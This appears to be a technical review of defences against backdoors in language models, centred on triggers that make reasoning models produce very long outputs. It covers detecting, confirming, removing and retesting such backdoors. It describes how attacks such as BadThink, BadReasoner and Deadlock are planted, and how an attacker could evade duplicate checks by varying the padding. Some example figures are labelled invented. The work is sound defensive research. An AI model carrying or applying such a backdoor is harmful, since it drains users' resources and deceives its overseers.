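The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens may also reveal a backdoor. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that make a model write one fixed piece of text. In normal writing, a model's confidence dips wherever several continuations are plausible. When a backdoored model produces its fixed text, there are few such dips, a pattern the researchers call sequence lock. ConfGuard raises an alarm when ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%.

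The fixed texts were a sentence with a web link, a piece of web-page code, and a command that downloads a malicious script. With the command as the target, ConfGuard detected an average of 97–99% of triggered responses from a Llama model, depending on the dataset, and flagged 2–8% of clean ones. It added 0.02 seconds to an average response time of 5.42 seconds.

The extended version, *ConfGuard* (2025), includes less favourable results. In the worst case, the method flagged 60% of a Qwen model's clean answers to multiple-choice questions. Detection on the same dataset was also poor when few training examples were poisoned, and approached 100% only when the poisoned share reached 15%. The researchers suggest the model hadn't seen the fixed text often enough to develop a strong lock.

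BadThink uses the same padding passage in every poisoned example. With 150 poisoned examples and three passes through the training data, the model is trained on that passage 450 times and on each clean example only three times, so it might reproduce the passage with unusual confidence. BadReasoner's padding and Li and colleagues' long summaries differ from example to example, so the model has no fixed text to memorise.

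The ten-token rule would cause too many false alarms on reasoning traces. In tests that stopped each response at 50 tokens, the rule flagged about 5% of clean responses in ordinary chat. If each further block of 50 tokens carried the same independent risk, the rule would flag about 26% of clean 300-token traces and virtually all clean 10,000-token ones. Reasoning models also copy numbers and restate equations, which probably produces long runs of near-certain tokens.

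A stricter rule could require a run of at least 100 confident tokens, or an unusually high share of them over a longer stretch. BadThink's padding is long enough for either rule to apply, but nobody has tested them on it. The defender would also need the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, which a service that hides the trace is unlikely to provide.

### The same passage under different questions

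A search for near-duplicates could find BadThink's shared opening passage. Nobody has tested this on an inflation backdoor, but the method is simple:

1. Remove the question, any quoted documents and the fixed parts of the prompt template from each trace.
2. List every sequence of eight consecutive words in what remains.
3. Look for pairs of traces that share many of these sequences, even though their questions are different.
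4. Read the shared passage and compare the two prompts to see what they have in common.

Suppose two triggered traces of 7,000 words each share a 5,000-word passage. About 71% of the eight-word sequences in one trace will also appear in the other. If the two versions of the passage differ in one word out of ten at random, an eight-word sequence stays the same with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the overlap falls to about 31%, still far more than one would expect from unrelated traces. If one word in three differs, the overlap is only about 3%.

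For heavily reworded passages, the defender could compare meanings instead. RecurGuard's similarity score would work if the defender compared each chunk with chunks from other traces as well as with earlier ones in the same trace. This would reveal general remarks that recur across unrelated questions, even if no chunk repeats within a trace. But clean traces also contain similar general remarks about planning and checking, so the defender would have to set the threshold using traces from a clean model.

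The search needs only two triggered requests, fewer than trigger mining needs. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, about 47,000 logged traces give a 95% chance of including at least two triggered ones. The two prompts can also reveal the trigger, since a stilted phrase that appears in both is an obvious one to try in an insertion test.

Comparing every pair of traces directly would be slow, because 47,000 traces make about 1.1 billion pairs. The defender can avoid this by building an index of which traces contain each word sequence. The defender could also search only the first few hundred words of each trace, or only the traces that the length monitor flagged.

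False matches will come from repeated questions, retried requests and stock openings such as "Okay, let me work through this". Requiring at least 50 consecutive shared words would remove most stock phrases, but it could miss a passage the model rewords. A clean model may also write the same standard proof or formula for two different problems. Running both questions on a clean copy of the model would show whether the shared passage is normal.

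A developer can run the same search on fine-tuning data before training. Even a basic duplicate check should find BadThink's poisoned examples. An attacker who wrote separate padding for each example would avoid this check and also remove the repeated text that might make ConfGuard effective.

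## Confirming an alarm and removing the backdoor

The checks so far can show that a request led to unusually long reasoning, and some also point to a phrase that may have caused it. To confirm a backdoor, the defender has to show that the phrase itself lengthens the reasoning, even on unrelated questions, and that it doesn't do so in a clean model.

Suppose the length monitor flags a school arithmetic problem that took 9,800 tokens. The prompt ends with "Painstakingly reexamine your ratiocinations". The defender could proceed as follows:

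1. Save the exact prompt, including any template and retrieved text, along with the trace, the settings and a copy of the model.
2. Rerun the request unchanged, both on the live service and on a separate server with settings known to work.
3. Remove the phrase, then try a plain equivalent in its place.
4. Add the phrase to unrelated easy questions.
5. Repeat all of this on a clean reference model.

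A backdoored model might give these results (invented, in median tokens over several runs):

| Prompt | Suspect model | Clean reference |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 9,800 | 340 |
| Phrase removed | 310 | 300 |
| "Double-check your reasoning thoroughly" instead | 420 | 390 |
| Unrelated questions without the phrase | 280 | 290 |
| Unrelated questions with the phrase | 9,500 | 330 |

On the unrelated questions, the phrase makes the suspect model's reasoning 34 times as long and the reference model's 1.1 times as long. The plain request to double-check lengthens both models' reasoning by about a third, as an ordinary instruction might. With enough runs to rule out chance, this is strong evidence of a backdoor. It doesn't show who planted the backdoor, or whether the association between the phrase and long reasoning arose by accident in training, but the repair is the same either way.

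A strong backdoor should lengthen the output in nearly every rerun. Liu and colleagues found that BadThink's trigger made the output more than twice the clean median length in 94% of samples on a 14-billion-parameter model. Some decoys lengthen output just as consistently, so consistency alone can't rule one out.

The runs without the phrase are a necessary baseline, but they won't expose the backdoor. In Li and colleagues' tests, poisoned models given an ordinary request for a short summary wrote 95–112% as much as clean ones.

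### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Same request again | Phrase removed | Phrase added to easy questions | Clean reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Long almost every time | Normal | Long | Normal throughout |
| Hard question | Usually long | Still long | Normal | Also long on the original question |
| Ordinary overthinking | Often long, but varies | Still long | No extra length from the phrase | Also long, if it is a clean copy of the same model |
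| Honest request for thoroughness | Longer | Shorter | Longer | Lengthens by a similar factor |
| Decoy task | Often long | Long until the side problem is removed | Normal without the side problem | Often long too, with the side problem in the trace |
| Serving fault | Long on the faulty server, normal on the other | No consistent change | No consistent change | Also long if the same fault affects it |

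A serving fault might be a wrong prompt template, a missing stop marker or a changed reasoning setting. It usually affects many unrelated requests and starts after a software update. If the delay rises but the token count doesn't, the server may be busy or a tool may be slow.

Some backdoors activate only on one kind of task, so the new questions should include a few of the same kind as the original. The reference model must also not share the suspect model's poisoned data or weights. If it does, the phrase will lengthen both models' reasoning, and the backdoor will look like an ordinary instruction.

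A customer of a hosted service can run most of these tests, and the paired prompts and token counts would give the provider something specific to investigate.

### Asking for shorter reasoning

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be brief. Yi and colleagues tried this on BadReasoner with a system prompt (an instruction the operator places before every conversation) that asked the model to solve problems "as concisely as possible". The table gives average token counts with zero, one and two trigger keywords, apparently all on GSM8K.

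| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 135 → 315 → 458 | 139 → 325 → 386 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 142 → 315 → 421 | 152 → 307 → 388 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 136 → 322 → 417 | 136 → 276 → 371 |
| Marco-o1 | 171 → 330 → 427 | 168 → 311 → 411 |
| QwQ 32B | 162 → 313 → 424 | 162 → 303 → 396 |

With two keywords, the instruction shortened the output by only 4–16%. Yi and colleagues suggest that the backdoor takes precedence over the system prompt. But the instruction also had no effect without a keyword, probably because these models were already terse, so the test doesn't show that the backdoor can override an instruction that otherwise works.

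Zhang and colleagues tested Deadlock against three methods for shortening reasoning. Chain of Draft asks for very short reasoning steps, Concise Chain-of-Thought tells the model to be concise, and NoThinking changes decoding to skip the marked reasoning section. With every method, all four models still reached the 4,000-token limit on every GSM8K question. The paper labels the figures below as average tokens, but the first row repeats times in seconds from another of the paper's tables, so the figures are almost certainly seconds per request.

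| Method | Phi-RM | Nemotron-Nano | R1-Qwen | R1-Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118.41 | 118.51 | 106.01 | 118.02 |
| Chain of Draft | 117.31 | 131.28 | 101.27 | 130.12 |
| Concise Chain-of-Thought | 105.08 | 108.14 | 96.38 | 102.56 |
| NoThinking | 103.44 | 117.34 | 109.34 | 112.25 |

Since every run produced the same number of tokens, the differences in time probably reflect hardware speed. NoThinking failed, which suggests that the loop can continue outside the marked reasoning section, so switching reasoning off may not stop this attack.

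### Blocking the phrase

Once the defender knows the trigger, a filter can remove it from incoming requests. This is useful in an emergency, but it leaves the backdoor in the model, and variants of the trigger may still activate it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of a five-token trigger and found that any three of the tokens often activated the backdoor in Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Some models also responded to triggers with similar meanings. They saw no clear pattern by model size or training method, so a defender has to test variants on the affected model.

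A list of exact phrases would also miss synonyms of "briefly", and might miss new sentences in BadThink's stilted style.

Deadlock is easier to block because its effect comes from one token's altered embedding. The filter should check the tokens the model receives, not the visible text, since the altered token could appear inside a longer string or look like an ordinary letter. Restoring the token's original embedding from the official model should remove the backdoor completely if the attacker changed nothing else. Zhang and colleagues don't test a repair.

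### Why repair needs the trigger

Further training on clean examples rarely removes a backdoor, because the examples don't contain the trigger and the model never learns a different response to it. Yi and colleagues trained a BadReasoner model on 100 new clean examples, with the same settings they had used to plant the backdoor. Its reasoning still grew markedly longer with each added keyword.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) compares clean training with training that includes a trigger, using backdoors that change the language, mood, capitalisation or content of the output. Clean training left the backdoors active. Adding one trigger to 1% of the training texts, each followed by its normal continuation, suppressed the targeted backdoor within 20 training steps, which at the batch size used amounts to about 200 texts containing the trigger.

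*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compares repairs on six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. The backdoors produce insults, refusals or code containing a planted key. The table shows the average percentage of triggered requests that still produced the attacker's output.

| Repair | Uses the trigger? | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5 | 99.1 |
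| Training on clean examples | No | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Training on clean examples with the trigger inserted | Yes | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| Targeted weight edit (NEEDLE) | Yes | 1.7 | 5.0 |

The averages for training with the trigger combine very different results. This training reduced the success rates of the insult and refusal backdoors to 1% or less, but the code backdoors still worked 84–92% of the time, probably because the training examples were general instructions and the code backdoors respond to programming requests. A defender repairing an inflation backdoor should therefore insert the trigger into every kind of task the model handles, not just the arithmetic problems used to confirm the backdoor.

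NEEDLE compares the model's internal state with and without the trigger, finds the direction in which the trigger moves it, and edits the weights so that later layers can't add anything in that direction. General ability fell by less than 1% on average. But without a safeguard for the model's normal refusals, one such edit raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points, because the backdoor's direction overlapped with refusal. An inflation backdoor might similarly overlap with careful reasoning, so removing it could hurt performance on hard problems, though nobody has tested this.

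### Unlearning a length backdoor

Of these studies, only Li and colleagues report successfully repairing a model with a length backdoor. They inserted the trigger their search had recovered into 150 clean examples with short summaries and 150 with long ones, left the summaries unchanged, and briefly fine-tuned the model on the results. This trains the model to follow the length instruction whether or not the trigger is present. They then measured the effect of the real trigger, which sometimes differed from the recovered one.

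The table shows the length with the trigger as a percentage of the length of the same model's short summaries, before and after the repair. Each figure is an average over ten poisoned models.

| Material and trigger | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-1B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, "seriously" | 672.7 → 103.4 | 681.4 → 101.5 | 618.4 → 101.3 | 642.5 → 100.2 |
| Legal, "Tell me seriously" | 675.4 → 100.4 | 726.8 → 100.9 | 671.3 → 112.8 | 701.5 → 108.4 |
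| News, "seriously" | 191.6 → 102.5 | 164.3 → 101.3 | 187.0 → 105.7 | 212.6 → 103.3 |
| News, "Tell me seriously" | 228.8 → 104.3 | 219.5 → 105.1 | 191.5 → 100.8 | 197.6 → 113.5 |

Clean models score between 99.7% and 106.4%, so 13 of the 16 results fall within or very close to the normal range and three are slightly above it. The legal results are especially convincing because the average would have been about 160% if even one model in ten had kept a sevenfold increase. The repair also worked when the search had recovered only part of the trigger.

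Li and colleagues give no quality scores after the repair and don't say whether the models still write long summaries on request, so the side effects are unknown. Their percentage is also relative to the length of the repaired model's own short summaries, so it would fall if the repair made those longer. That seems unlikely because the training examples include short summaries, but they don't report the absolute lengths, which would settle it.

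The repair results also omit the "Briefly" trigger. The published recipe doesn't seem to suit it, because this trigger replaces the length instruction. Followed literally, the recipe would pair "Briefly summarize the above text" with both short and long summaries. A defender would have to use only the short summaries and probably include synonyms.

For a reasoning model, the equivalent would be to add the trigger to a few hundred varied questions and train the model on a clean model's normal traces. For BadReasoner, the examples should include different numbers of keywords. Training towards a normal trace is safer than only penalising the long one. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) warns that training a model away from the attacker's output can redirect the trigger to a different output. In a reasoning model, the trigger might then cut the reasoning short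 and cause wrong answers.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger could plant a second backdoor and unlearn it, hoping that this also removes the first. Bouger and colleagues found that unlearning one backdoor sometimes suppresses another. In one Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French, but backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of others. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests both steps, planting a second backdoor and then unlearning it. Planting it erased most of the original backdoors even before the unlearning step, but the original trigger could start to produce the new backdoor's behaviour. This makes the method too unpredictable to rely on for a model in service.

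### Rollback and tracing the source

If a trusted earlier version exists, going back to it is safer than repairing the tampered model. A confirmed trigger makes that version easier to find, because the defender can test saved checkpoints with the trigger. With 16 checkpoints, the defender can find where the effect first appears in about four tests by starting with the middle checkpoint and repeatedly halving the range. The effect may be weak at first, so going back a little further is prudent.

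Rollback also discards legitimate training since that checkpoint, and repeating that training on the same data would reintroduce the backdoor. A team that downloaded a tampered model has no earlier version of its own to restore, so it should replace the model with the official release. A customer of a hosted service can only switch to another model or version.

To find the source, a developer can search the training data for the trigger and its variants, then check everything else from the same contributor. The data may contain few poisoned examples, or none in the case of Deadlock. BadReasoner needed only about 20 poisoned examples for each number of keywords, and BadThink was fully effective on two models at a 10% poisoning rate, the lowest tested.

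A defender who doesn't have the training data can try to make the model reproduce some of it, as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' trigger search, and compare the output with public datasets. The text may not match word for word.

The trigger may also have arrived in a prompt template or a retrieved document. Old versions can show when the trigger first appeared and which requests it affected. Correcting the template stops those requests from activating the backdoor, but the model still needs repair or replacement.

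### Retesting the repaired model

The retest should use questions that played no part in the repair, and should include:

- the original trigger, its fragments, synonyms and other phrases in the same style
- every kind of task the model handles
- answer accuracy and refusals, in case the trigger now has a different effect
- ordinary requests for both short and thorough reasoning
- a fresh search for triggers, if the defender has the weights

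If 300 varied prompts produce no inflation, the defender can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, but only for prompts like those tested.

A test with the original trigger can miss a backdoor that survived the repair. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) repaired image classifiers until the original trigger worked no better than chance, then found other patterns that still activated the backdoor more than 90% of the time. Their search made many small changes to an image's pixels, which is harder to do with text. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Deadlock's optimised embedding with the nearest real tokens, the attack stopped working. Alternative triggers may therefore be harder to find for a language model, but testing only the known phrase can't rule them out.
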